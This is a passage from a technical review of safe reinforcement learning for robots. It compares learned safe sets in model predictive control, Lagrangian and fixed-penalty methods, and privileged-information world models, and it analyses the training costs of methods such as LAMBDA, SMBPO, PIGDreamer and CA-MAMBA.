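A designer can work out the safe set for a braking car by hand, but not for a robot arm with seven joints. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* trains a network to estimate each state's safety value, which is the smallest clearance the arm would have if it acted as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means the arm is already violating a safety constraint or can no longer avoid violating one. Each plan must end in a state with a value of at least 0.05.

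In simulation, the arm carried a heavy load round an obstacle from 100 random starting states. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the average planning time per step:

| Horizon | Safe with learned set | Safe without it | Time with learned set | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 53% | 34 ms | 10 ms |
| 8 | 81% | 70% | 29 ms | 13 ms |
| 10 | 84% | 81% | 30 ms | 16 ms |
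| 12 | 84% | 83% | 31 ms | 19 ms |
| 15 | 88% | 84% | 35 ms | 23 ms |

The learned set helped most at short horizons, as one would expect if it compensates for a short horizon. But the ordinary planner with ten steps was about as safe as the new planner with six, and took half the time.

The result on the real arm was more favourable, although each method had only ten trials. At a 12-step horizon, the arm avoided a virtual obstacle in 80% of trials with the learned set and 30% without it. The load was 7.5 kilograms, slightly more than the 6.8 kilograms assumed in training.

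In the simulations, 83 of the 500 runs with the learned set failed. With an exact safety value and a solver that always found an acceptable plan, no run that began in the safe set would have failed. In 72 of the 83 failed runs, the solver had earlier failed to meet the terminal constraint, even though the network still classified the arm's current state as safe. The learned value changes sharply in places, which makes the constraint hard for a gradient-based solver to satisfy. A larger safety margin can make this worse, because it tightens a constraint that is already hard to meet.

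Derajić limits the effect of network errors by starting with the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The network learns only how much to subtract from that distance to account for the robot's motion, and this amount can't be negative. An error therefore can't place a known obstacle inside the safe set, but the network can still underestimate the stopping distance.

### Staying safe while learning the dynamics

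Early in training, a robot has a poor model and needs to visit unfamiliar states to improve it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a terminal safe set to make this exploration safe. Its method, SageDynX, learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which give a prediction and a range of uncertainty for every state and action. SageDynX treats every model within that range as possible.

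A plan is acceptable only if it satisfies the constraints and ends in the safe set under all of these models. Among acceptable plans, SageDynX searches for one that would reach a poorly understood state under at least one possible model. The robot then either reaches that state and collects useful data, or ends up elsewhere and gains information from the difference between the predicted and actual paths.

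The robot can start a new plan without first going back to the safe set, as long as it always has a safe way back. It explores until the return it can guarantee is close to the best return any possible model allows.

The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- The true dynamics are smooth, and the designer knows a bound on their complexity.
- Random disturbances never exceed a known size.
- The robot starts in a known safe set, and a known controller can keep it there under every possible model.
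- The robot can travel between any two states in the set without leaving it.
- For the result about reward, the robot already knows the dynamics inside the set to within a small tolerance.

Under these conditions and a technical one on how fast data reduce uncertainty, Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the robot never violates a constraint, even during learning. It also finishes exploring in finite time and finds a policy that is nearly optimal, but only for reward over a fixed number of steps. A robot can therefore stay safe indefinitely and still miss reward beyond its horizon.

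Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a drone that had to trace a heart shape and a car that had to follow a racetrack. They measured how far each method fell short of a controller that knew the true dynamics. Over ten runs per task, SageDynX's total shortfall was about a tenth of that of two baselines, one that never updated its model and one that explored before pursuing reward. Planning an action for the car took about 32 milliseconds. The drone had six state variables and the car four, so both tasks were far simpler than control from camera images. The method would work with other kinds of model with a similar error bound, but neural-network ensembles normally don't have one.

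### Safe subgoals for long tasks

Breaking the task into short pieces is another way to cope with a short horizon. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, in which a high-level policy chooses a subgoal about ten steps away and a low-level policy tries to reach it. When Point faces its row of hazards, the first subgoal might be a spot near the end of the row. ITES is a learner because it uses its world model only in training, but a planner could in principle aim for such subgoals too.

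The high-level policy accounts for long-range danger using a classifier, which estimates whether each subgoal is itself safe, and a cost critic, which estimates the cost of the rest of the episode. Gorbov and colleagues found that the classifier wasn't enough on its own, since the policy could choose a spot that was safe but hard to reach because it lay behind an obstacle. The low-level policy learns to avoid unsafe states on the way to each subgoal by training on short imagined rollouts.

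In a C-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in 88% of episodes with ITES, at an average cost of 15.2 against a limit of 25. SafeDreamer had a cost of 13 but never reached the goal. In a harder W-shaped maze, ITES succeeded in 35% of episodes and SafeDreamer in none. This is the same failure as Point standing still. The robot had to move away from its goal to get around a wall, and the methods without subgoals didn't learn to.

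The subgoals seem to account for most of the success. In the C-shaped maze, a baseline with subgoals and a simple Lagrange multiplier reached the goal about as often as ITES, which mainly reduced the cost by 42%. The standard deviation of ITES's cost across five runs was 17.3, so some runs may have exceeded the limit even though the average did not.

Gorbov and colleagues also tested a version without a high-level policy on the easier Point goal task. It was much less safe, and they could not extend its imagined rollouts beyond ten steps because the world model's predictions diverged. But a safe subgoal offers less protection than a terminal safe set, because it specifies only a position, and a robot could arrive there too fast to avoid the next hazard.

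### The cost of relying on learned estimates

A planner that uses critics has to train them, as a learner does, and its safety beyond the horizon depends on how well they are trained. The cost classifier in ITES recognised only 20% to 30% of the dangerous states in the C-shaped maze after 30,000 random steps, and needed about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate. A planner that relied on such an estimate early in training would miss most of the dangerous states.

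A critic can also accurately estimate the value of the wrong behaviour. In LOOP, the planner controls the robot, but the critic learns the value of a separate policy trained alongside it. Sikchi and colleagues found that training could become unstable when the planner and policy behaved very differently, so they keep the planner's actions close to the policy's. When they tried a critic that estimated the value of all the robot's past behaviour, including its early mistakes, the planner performed poorly.

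Learned estimates also make a planner somewhat less flexible. If engineers add a forbidden zone at deployment, a planner can immediately avoid it within the horizon. A cost critic trained before the zone existed won't account for the zone until engineers retrain the critic, unless the critic takes the layout as an input, as Derajić's networks do.

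## How costs enter a policy's updates inside the model

A learner also trains critics, but it uses them before execution to adjust a policy network's weights until high-cost actions become unlikely, rather than during execution to compare plans. The designer has to decide how much a predicted cost should count against a predicted reward in each adjustment.

### One training cycle

LAMBDA, the camera-based learner of As and colleagues, first collects some experience with random actions. It then repeats the following steps:

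1. *Update the model.* Draw 32 stored sequences of 50 steps each from memory and train the world model on them.
2. *Choose starting points.* Convert the images in these sequences into 1,600 latent states.
3. *Imagine.* From each latent state, let the current policy choose an action, predict the next latent state, and continue for 15 steps. Predict the reward and cost of every step.
4. *Estimate long-run values.* Combine these predictions with the critics' estimates of what comes later, and train the critics on the result.
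5. *Update the policy.* Change its weights to increase reward and, as far as the constraint requires, to reduce cost. Then adjust the price on cost.
6. *Act.* After 100 rounds of steps 1 to 5, run the robot for one episode with the policy alone and add the new experience to memory.

LAMBDA runs step 3 in five versions of its model to account for uncertainty, so it simulates 12 million steps for each real episode.

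Short rollouts can cover a long task because they start from stored states. Some start beside a hazard and others near the goal, even if the robot would need hundreds of steps to get from one to the other. However, the memory also holds states that only earlier, worse policies visited, so Zanger and colleagues prefer starting states from past policies that resemble the current one.

Because unsafe steps become rarer as the policy improves, As and colleagues give them extra weight when they train the cost predictor.

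Learners differ in how much real data they use for the policy update. SMBPO, the fixed-penalty method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, trains on batches with 10% real and 90% imagined steps. LAMBDA updates its policy on imagined steps only. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that methods that train only on imagined steps depend especially heavily on the quality of the latent state. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends this approach to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. It predicts video of what would happen after each short series of actions and trains the policy entirely on these predictions, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost.

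### How a 15-step rollout can reflect later costs

LAMBDA's model rollouts are 15 steps long and SMBPO's only 10, no longer than many planners' horizons. Costs beyond the rollout can affect either method's policy updates only through its critics.

In LAMBDA, the long-run cost estimate for a state combines the predicted cost of the next step, the cost critic's value for the state after it, and the same estimate calculated one step later:

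$$\hat C_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\omega)\,\hat V_C(s_{t+1}) + \omega\,\hat C_{t+1}\big], \qquad \hat C_H = \hat V_C(s_H)$$

The weight ω is 0.95, and the discount factor γ for cost is 0.995. The critic's value at the end of the rollout accounts for all later costs. If a policy incurs cost at a steady rate and the critic is accurate, the 15 predicted costs make up about 5% of the estimate for the first state, and the critic supplies the rest.

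SMBPO relies on its critic even more directly. It trains the critic on single steps, moving the value of each state and action towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Its 10-step rollouts determine which imagined states it learns from, but it never adds up rewards along them.

A critic acquires this long view gradually. Suppose the current policy drives Point into a hazard 60 steps away and takes 20 steps to cross it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the hazard's edge is 18.2. At first the critic outputs zero everywhere, so a 15-step rollout from the present state shows no cost at all. Rollouts from stored states closer to the hazard do reach it, and they teach the critic that a state 15 steps away has a cost of about 15.7. Rollouts from 30 steps away can then end in such a state and pick up its value, and so on back along the path:

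| Distance from the hazard | Correct long-run cost |
|---|---|
| 15 steps | 15.7 |
| 30 steps | 13.5 |
| 45 steps | 11.6 |
| 60 steps | 10.0 |

Until the cost has spread back this far, the learner accounts for costs no further ahead than a planner that looks 15 steps ahead without a critic. Any error in the estimated value at 15 steps also spreads to the values of earlier states.

Zanger and colleagues had this problem with their own learner. When they lengthened the rollouts on a fixed schedule, from 3 steps to 15 or from 5 to 25, the critics' estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. They say that short rollouts limit the model's errors but also make the critics learn largely from their own estimates, which can become unstable.

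### A fixed penalty that outweighs any reward

SMBPO builds the constraint into the reward. In its modified problem, an agent that violates the constraint stays in violation forever and receives a reward of −C at every step. C must be large enough that every safe action scores higher than every unsafe one.

An unsafe action leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state, so a violation follows within H\* steps. At best, the agent earns the maximum reward r_max on every step until then, and −C on every step afterwards. Its total discounted reward is at most

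$$\frac{r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\,\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns only the minimum reward r_min on every step, its total is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better if

$$r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\,\gamma^{H^*} < r_{\min}$$

which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest sufficient penalties are:

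| H\* | C must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

The first few values look small because the agent receives the penalty on every later step. At H\* = 10, an agent can collect at most 9.56 in discounted reward before the violation, and a penalty of 0.106 on each step afterwards cancels that out. For the drone that runs out of battery over the sea, with an H\* of 12,000 steps, C would have more than 50 digits, and a network could hardly learn accurate values on that scale.

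Underestimating H\* makes the penalty too weak. Suppose the designer uses the penalty for 10 steps, but the braking car needs 20. Driving at full reward into an unavoidable crash then has a total value of up to 9.6. If the safe alternative earns less than about 0.1 per step, it scores lower, and the optimal policy would crash.

#### What the theorem assumes

With exact dynamics and a sufficient C, an optimal policy for the modified problem always acts safely. The paper's main theorem extends this result to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's value under this rule is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest value is safe. The theorem assumes that:

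- the environment is deterministic, and the designer can identify every violation;
- a finite H\* exists, and C satisfies the inequality for it;
- the predicted set always contains the true next state;
- the agent has computed the worst-case values exactly and always takes the action with the highest one.

In unfamiliar states, the predicted set may have to be so large that no action reaches the required value, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. According to the paper, suitable actions plausibly exist in states the agent has already visited.

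The practical algorithm departs from most of these conditions. Its ensemble may not contain the true outcome. At each step of a rollout it picks one member at random, so the critic learns an average over the models instead of the worst case. The paper reports that averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and hindered exploration. H\* is unknown, so the rollout length of 10 steps may not exceed it. The algorithm also takes r_min and r_max from the rewards observed so far, which may make the range too narrow and C too small. Finally, the policy chooses actions with some randomness to encourage exploration, so it does not always take the best one.

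The experiments therefore test the penalty itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. Simulated robots had to run without falling or flipping over, and a violation ended the episode. A version with C = 0 learned about as efficiently but caused more violations. Larger fixed values of C reduced violations but slowed learning.

The paper's appendix also derives a penalty for stochastic systems, meant to rule out any action whose risk of an eventual violation is at least p. The formula fails because it divides by qγ^H − p, which is negative because q, the assumed minimum risk within H steps, is no larger than p. No positive penalty can therefore satisfy the original inequality. Raising the penalty C lowers the value of an action with a risk just below p at least as much as that of an action with a risk just above p, so it cannot separate them. A designer who wants to permit some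 risk but limit it needs a constraint, not just a large penalty.

### LAMBDA's adjustable price

LAMBDA lets the designer choose a cost limit and adjusts the price to meet it. Its method, the *augmented Lagrangian*, subtracts the following amount from the policy's predicted reward:

$$\Psi = \lambda\,(J_C-d) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,(J_C-d)^2$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier and μ is a second number, the penalty weight. If the cost is so far below the limit that λ + μ(J_C − d) is negative, LAMBDA uses a constant instead, so it doesn't reward the policy for reducing cost further. After each policy update, the multiplier changes to

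$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \mu\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Suppose the multiplier is 0.5, the penalty weight is 0.1, the policy's cost is 35 and the limit is 25. The new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5. If the cost then falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 1.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.0. It keeps falling until the cost returns to 25 or the multiplier reaches zero. These numbers only illustrate the rule. The starting values used by As and colleagues are far smaller, with a multiplier of 0.000001 and a penalty weight of 0.000000005.

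The squared term makes the policy respond sooner. With an ordinary multiplier of 0.5, the first update would penalize each extra unit of cost by 0.5, and the penalty would rise to 1.5 only at the next update. In the augmented version, the slope of Ψ at a cost of 35 is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5, so the first update already uses the higher penalty.

The world model is a differentiable network, so LAMBDA can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted rewards and costs that follow. It passes this information back through the model to the policy's weights. LAMBDA also estimates the J_C in the update by averaging the long-run cost estimates over all the imagined states. A real collision affects the multiplier only after the model and critic have learned from it.

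To test the effect of the cost term, As and colleagues removed it and left the rest of LAMBDA unchanged. On the easier Point goal, Point button and Car goal tasks, the full method earned about the same reward as this unsafe version. Both versions failed to learn Point push. By the end of training, the full method's average episode cost was between 9 and 23 on all six tasks, below the limit of 25.

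### Model-free algorithms on imagined data

Some methods run an existing model-free algorithm on experience simulated by the model. Zanger and colleagues do this with Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization, which predicts how each policy update will affect cost before making it.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage*, which is how much more cost follows an action than follows the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If L_C is the average cost advantage, in the model, of the actions that the new policy π′ would choose, the update must satisfy

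$$J_C(\pi) + \frac{L_C(\pi')}{1-\gamma} \le d$$

Suppose the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25. The algorithm can accept a change that adds 3 to the predicted cost, but not one that adds 7. Another condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the prediction is reliable only for small changes. The algorithm solves for its multiplier afresh at every update, so it doesn't have to wait for the multiplier to adjust gradually.

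Zanger and colleagues derive how wrong the predicted change in cost can be:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{4\,\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\,\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\Big]$$

Here ε_π is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities in any state, and ε_m is the largest error in the model's probabilities. δ is the largest mismatch between the cost values of two successive states and the cost incurred between them. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and ε_π = 0.01, the bound is about 4 for an exact model and about 12 for ε_m = 0.01. With that model error, an update with a predicted cost of 23 could have a true cost of 35.

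The algorithm would have to make tiny updates to guarantee that it stays within the limit. Zanger and colleagues instead replace the largest errors with averages and bound the policy change and the model error separately. This makes the algorithm practical but weakens the guarantee. In their tests on simulated four-legged and two-legged robots, the method eventually found safe policies but kept to the limit slightly less well during training than the model-free methods did. They attribute this to poor advantage estimates early on. Preliminary trials on Safety Gym went badly, which they blame on incomplete observations and strong correlations between the variables that the model had to predict.

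#### A limit for part of an episode

MBPPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with a multiplier and an ensemble of eight networks, also uses advantages. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind subtract λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. If an action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5, the result at λ = 1 is 0.5, so the update makes the action more likely. Raising λ to 1.5 changes the result to −0.25, so the update makes the action less likely.

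Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, point out a difficulty with short rollouts. Their episodes last 750 steps, but their rollouts cover only the first 80. The multiplier depends only on the cost within those 80 steps, with no critic to estimate the cost of the remaining steps. A policy could therefore stay under the limit of 18 in every rollout and far exceed it over a full episode. A planner without a cost critic has the same problem with costs beyond its planning horizon.

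Jayant and Bhatnagar found that policies still violated the constraint with the limit reduced in proportion, to 18 × 80/750 = 1.92, and they attribute this to errors in the model. Discounting may also contribute, because the algorithm discounts costs within a rollout, while the reported episode cost is presumably undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, a policy with evenly spread costs could reach about 26 per episode before its discounted cost over 80 steps exceeded 1.92.

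They therefore multiply the limit by a constant β that they choose by experiment. Lower values of β reduced real costs, but very low ones also reduced reward. With a suitable β, the method kept costs within the limit on the Point and Car goal tasks and earned more reward than SafeLOOP, the planner with a reward critic. Having to tune β against real costs is a weakness, because finding out that a value is bad requires unsafe trials.

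The algorithm keeps training in its current model as long as the latest update increases the return in at least six of the eight networks. Otherwise, it stops and collects new real data. This test doesn't include cost, so an update that increases cost can still pass.

### Prices that lag and oscillate

A multiplier that starts too low permits violations, and one that starts too high slows learning, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that multipliers may be unsuitable when safety during training is crucial.

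Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control engineering to explain why the cost oscillates around its limit. The ordinary multiplier adds up all past excesses over the limit, which is known as *integral control*. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is too high, even if the cost is already falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is at its peak and pushes the cost far below it. The multiplier then falls for too long, and the cost climbs back over the limit.

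Here is a simple example with a limit of 25. Suppose the policy's cost stays constant at a price of 1. For every 0.1 that the price is above 1, the cost falls by 0.5 per round, and it rises in the same way when the price is below 1. After each round, the price changes by 0.05 for each unit of cost above or below the limit. The last column shows what happens if the algorithm also adds 0.1 to the price for each unit of *current* excess:

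| Round | Cost, ordinary multiplier | Price after the round | Cost with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 | 1.40 | 33.0 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 1.74 | 22.1 |
| 7 | 16.8 | 0.68 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 25.7 | 0.22 | 25.3 |
| 13 | 33.3 | 1.23 | 25.2 |

With the ordinary multiplier, the cost returns to its starting value after 12 rounds. It rises above the limit in round 10, when the multiplier is near its lowest value. With the extra term, the cost falls below 25 in round 3 and never exceeds 25.4 afterwards.

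Stooke and colleagues add this *proportional* term and a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. In one of their experiments with a four-legged robot, the cost swung above and below its limit throughout training with the ordinary multiplier. The new version damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. They also note that the squared term of an augmented Lagrangian acts similarly to their proportional term. LAMBDA's squared term therefore already gives it some protection against oscillation.

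Researchers are still trying to reduce the multiplier's oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the ordinary multiplier and the version of Stooke and colleagues have the form of special cases of this method. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), an augmented Lagrangian kept the multiplier steadier than an ordinary Lagrangian did and reached the safety threshold much faster. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers methods that train a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. These multipliers oscillate even more, partly because the network can wrongly extend the high values near a hazard to safe states around it.

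A learned model can reduce the harm the oscillation does. LAMBDA updates its Lagrange multiplier 100 times between episodes, so many of the bad policies along the way never control the robot. But these updates use the imagined cost, which may be wrong. Suppose the multiplier is 1.5, the cost limit is 25 and the real cost is 35, but the model and critic estimate it at 20. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the multiplier falls by 0.5 per update and reaches zero after three updates, while the real cost is still well over the limit.

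*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) extends such methods to teams of agents. It raises the questions of which cost signal should be used to update the multiplier and how to tell whether the model or the multiplier is responsible when the team exceeds its cost limit. Comparing imagined and real costs would help answer the second question. If both exceed the limit, the multiplier is probably too low or adapts too slowly. If only the real cost does, the problem is in the model or the critic.

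### Cost limits near zero

A cost limit of zero causes problems for policy learning as well as planning. If the critic outputs 0.01 for a safe policy, the multiplier rises at every update. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it grows by 1 every 1,000 updates, and the policy eventually gives up reward to avoid a nonexistent danger.

A small positive limit avoids this, and several camera-based experiments use a limit of 2. The cost critic then has to be much more accurate, because an error of 1 is 4% of a limit of 25 but 50% of a limit of 2. That accuracy is also harder to achieve, because a policy that meets such a low limit produces few unsafe examples to learn from.

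Capping the multiplier also keeps it from growing without bound. But if the task requires a multiplier above the cap, the algorithm can't enforce the limit.

### No check when the policy acts

LAMBDA doesn't use the cost critic, the multiplier or the cost limit when it acts. If the policy outputs an action that drives the robot into a hazard, the robot takes that action, even if the critic would have estimated a very high cost for it.

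The training constraint covers only an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still be dangerous in a rare situation. If that situation becomes common after deployment, for example because someone rearranges the furniture, the policy can exceed its limit even though its weights haven't changed. A planner's check applies to the robot's current situation, although it can fail too.

A filter based on the cost critic would catch some of the policy's mistakes, but the policy was trained with the same critic, so the critic's errors would affect both.

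### PIGDreamer and learning from incomplete observations

LAMBDA failed the Point push task because the box hid the goal from the camera. It solved the task safely once As and colleagues made the box partly transparent. The critics and the Lagrange multiplier can't make up for information that the policy doesn't have.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, use the fact that a simulator has much more information than the robot's camera. During training, their learner also receives *privileged information*, such as the exact positions of the goal and hazards and the robot's speed. It trains two world models, one on camera images and one on the privileged data. It uses the extra information in three places:

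- *Latent states.* It trains the camera model's latent states to resemble states built from both the images and the privileged data. The policy can then infer some of what the camera doesn't show directly.
- *Predictors.* The networks that predict reward and cost receive privileged information, so they can recognise a hazard that is out of view.
- *Critics.* The reward and cost critics receive it too.

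The two models run side by side to simulate 15 steps. At each step, the policy chooses an action using only the camera model's state, and both models predict the result. An augmented Lagrangian then keeps the estimated cost within the limit. After training, the robot needs only the camera model and the policy.

This differs from first training a policy that has more information and then training a camera-based policy to imitate it. The first policy may swerve round a hazard that the camera images don't show, so the camera-based policy has no way to determine when to swerve. In the tests below, a baseline of this kind had an average reward of 1.08 and an average cost of 11.87, the worst of the five methods on both measures.

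Huang, Wang and colleagues also argue from a theorem that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. The proof compares the best values that agents with and without full information could achieve. Extra information can only raise the best achievable reward, and they apply the same inequality to cost. But a safe agent tries to minimise cost, which full information would help it do, so the inequality should be reversed. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion about risk, and the case for PIGDreamer depends on its experiments.

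On three tasks from a benchmark called Guard, they compared it with SafeDreamer, which learns without privileged information:

| Task | Reward, SafeDreamer | Reward, PIGDreamer | Cost, SafeDreamer | Cost, PIGDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, eight hazards | 2.54 | 14.18 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Ant, eight "ghosts" | 10.67 | 15.76 | 0.93 | 2.28 |
| Humanoid, eight hazards | 0.34 | 2.09 | 10.80 | 10.56 |
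| Average | 4.52 | 10.68 | 4.24 | 4.59 |

PIGDreamer's average reward was more than twice the other method's, but its training took 28% longer. It was not safer on average, and neither method came close to meeting a cost limit of 2 with the humanoid robot.

PIGDreamer's safety results on Safety-Gymnasium are inconsistent. Huang, Wang and colleagues write that it meets its constraints with nearly zero cost. But in their comparison with model-free methods, its average cost over four tasks is 6.0, three times its limit of 2, and it reaches 12.5 on the easier Point button task. Elsewhere in the paper, its costs on the same tasks are mostly around 1. The results are weaker evidence that PIGDreamer reliably stays within the limit than that it earns higher reward from a limited camera view.

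The extra information also has limits. On the Point button task, which has moving obstacles, PIGDreamer did not outperform SafeDreamer, and even an agent that received the privileged information directly did no better. When Huang, Wang and colleagues stopped aligning the latent states but kept the better-informed critics, the method gained little across the whole benchmark over a version with no privileged information. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the policy could infer from its own camera.

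## How many real interactions and violations the model saves

A robot that learns mostly from imagined rollouts takes fewer real steps in training, and so has fewer chances to hit something. The total cost of training is the cost rate ρ multiplied by the number of real steps T:

$$\text{total training cost} = \rho \times T$$

A learned model could lower either factor. The evidence that it lowers T is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers ρ.

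### Why a model reduces the number of real steps

PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization evaluate the current policy from steps it has just taken. Once the policy changes, those steps no longer describe its behaviour, so the algorithm discards them and collects new ones. A model can keep learning from the old steps, because what happens when Point brakes at a given speed doesn't depend on which policy applied the brakes. The learner can then start from any stored state and use the model to predict where the new policy would lead.

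Imagined steps can far outnumber real ones. LAMBDA uses 12 million imagined steps per episode, or 12,000 for every real step. In one version of Zanger and colleagues' learner, real samples made up about 3% of the training data on one task and 5% on another.

Imagined collisions are also harmless, but a robot that has to learn its cost function needs some real collisions first. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* avoids this by having the engineer specify the unsafe states, so a program can recognise a violation the first time one appears in a rollout. Yarden As and colleagues think similar knowledge could let LAMBDA learn a safe policy without any real violations, but they leave this problem open.

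Part of the saving comes from reusing old data, which doesn't require imagined rollouts. Safe SLAC uses no imagined rollouts and needed only about 40% more real samples to match LAMBDA on the harder Point goal task. By that measure, the rollouts cut the number of real steps by less than a third. The tenfold savings below all come from comparisons with algorithms that discard their data, so they probably overstate what the rollouts contribute.

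### A higher cost rate with a lower total

As and colleagues trained LAMBDA for 1 million steps on three Safety Gym tasks and 2 million on three others. They trained the model-free baselines for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the task with the four-legged Doggo. One baseline, TRPO-Lagrangian, combines a Lagrange multiplier with an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

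To compare training costs, they divided each method's cost rate by that of PPO without a constraint. On the easier Point goal task, the result was 0.483 for LAMBDA and 0.405 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so LAMBDA was about 19% worse per step. But it took a tenth as many steps:

$$\frac{0.405 \times 10}{0.483 \times 1} \approx 8.4$$

LAMBDA's cost rate of 0.034 gives 34,000 unsafe steps in total. TRPO-Lagrangian took about 290,000, roughly eight times as many. LAMBDA's final policy also earned about twice the return.

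The same calculation for all six tasks gives:

| Task | LAMBDA's cost rate relative to TRPO-Lagrangian's | Total cost, LAMBDA | Total cost, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, easier | 1.19 | 34,000 | 290,000 |
| Point goal, harder | 0.75 | 43,000 | 570,000 |
| Car goal | 1.35 | 36,000 | 270,000 |
| Point push | 0.98 | 34,000 | 170,000 |
| Point button | 1.35 | 76,000 | 280,000 |
| Doggo goal | 1.23 | 92,000 | 3,700,000 |

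LAMBDA had the higher rate of unsafe steps on four tasks but the lower total on all six. Its finished policies met the cost limit on every task, but during training its rate exceeded the permitted 0.025 on all tasks except Point push. Even its smallest total, 34,000 unsafe steps, would be unacceptable for a real robot among people.

These totals also depend on when the experimenter stops training. The baselines trained for 10 million steps because the benchmark's protocol requires it. If TRPO-Lagrangian had stopped improving after 3 million, an engineer could have stopped there and avoided many of the interactions and violations.

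### Cost until the policy is good enough

Zanger and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the cost until each method first produces a policy that meets the limit and earns a chosen return. They used three tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot runs forward while keeping its distance from walls that can topple. In the second, a two-legged robot runs behind a moving object and must not get too close. In the third, the four-legged robot runs in a circle inside a corridor. The table gives the total cost in thousands:

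| Task | Their learner | Constrained Policy Optimization | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

Compared with the best baseline on each task, the learner reduced the total cost by factors of about 21, 1.7 and 14. The result for the moving object shows that using 10 to 20 times fewer samples does not always reduce the total cost by as much. The comparison is limited because the baselines had only two runs each, against four for the learner, and because the learner could calculate the cost of imagined states exactly from a known formula.

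*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* also measures harm directly, by plotting each method's return against its number of violations so far. Its four simulated robots are a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The usual versions of some of these tasks give the robot a bonus for every step it stays upright. The paper removes this bonus so that the reward doesn't already encourage safety.

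Over five runs per method, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safe methods, with far fewer violations. Without the penalty, it learned about as efficiently but caused more violations, so a model can help a robot learn to run quickly without making it safer.

### A 2026 comparison with teams of agents

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (October 2026) reports the savings in more detail. Its method, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents in a shared world model with a single Lagrange multiplier. The paper compares CA-MAMBA with two model-free methods, MACPO (a team version of Constrained Policy Optimization) and MAPPO-Lagrangian (a team version of PPO with a multiplier).

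The first benchmark, SMAC, consists of battles in the computer game StarCraft. Each allied unit is an agent, and the cost is the number of units lost. If the battle ends with enemies still alive, surviving allied units normally count as lost too, so the team can't keep its cost down by refusing to fight. The experiments covered 24 configurations, with two cost limits for each of 12 maps.

After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 configurations and a higher win rate in 22. The paper then checked how much more experience MAPPO-Lagrangian, the stronger baseline, needed to match CA-MAMBA's results on both measures. It checked at 5, 10, 20 and 50 times as many interactions. Leaving out one configuration in which CA-MAMBA never won, the results were:

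| Interactions MAPPO-Lagrangian needed | Configurations |
|---|---|
| up to 5 times as many | 3 |
| 5 to 10 times | 7 |
| 10 to 20 times | 3 |
| 20 to 50 times | 5 |
| more than 50 times | 5 |

The median is therefore between 10 and 20 times. With 50 times the data, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both cost and win rate in 18 of the 24 configurations. The model made learning much faster but didn't produce a better final policy. CA-MAMBA also failed to meet any of the zero-casualty limits and met only 5 of the 12 looser ones.

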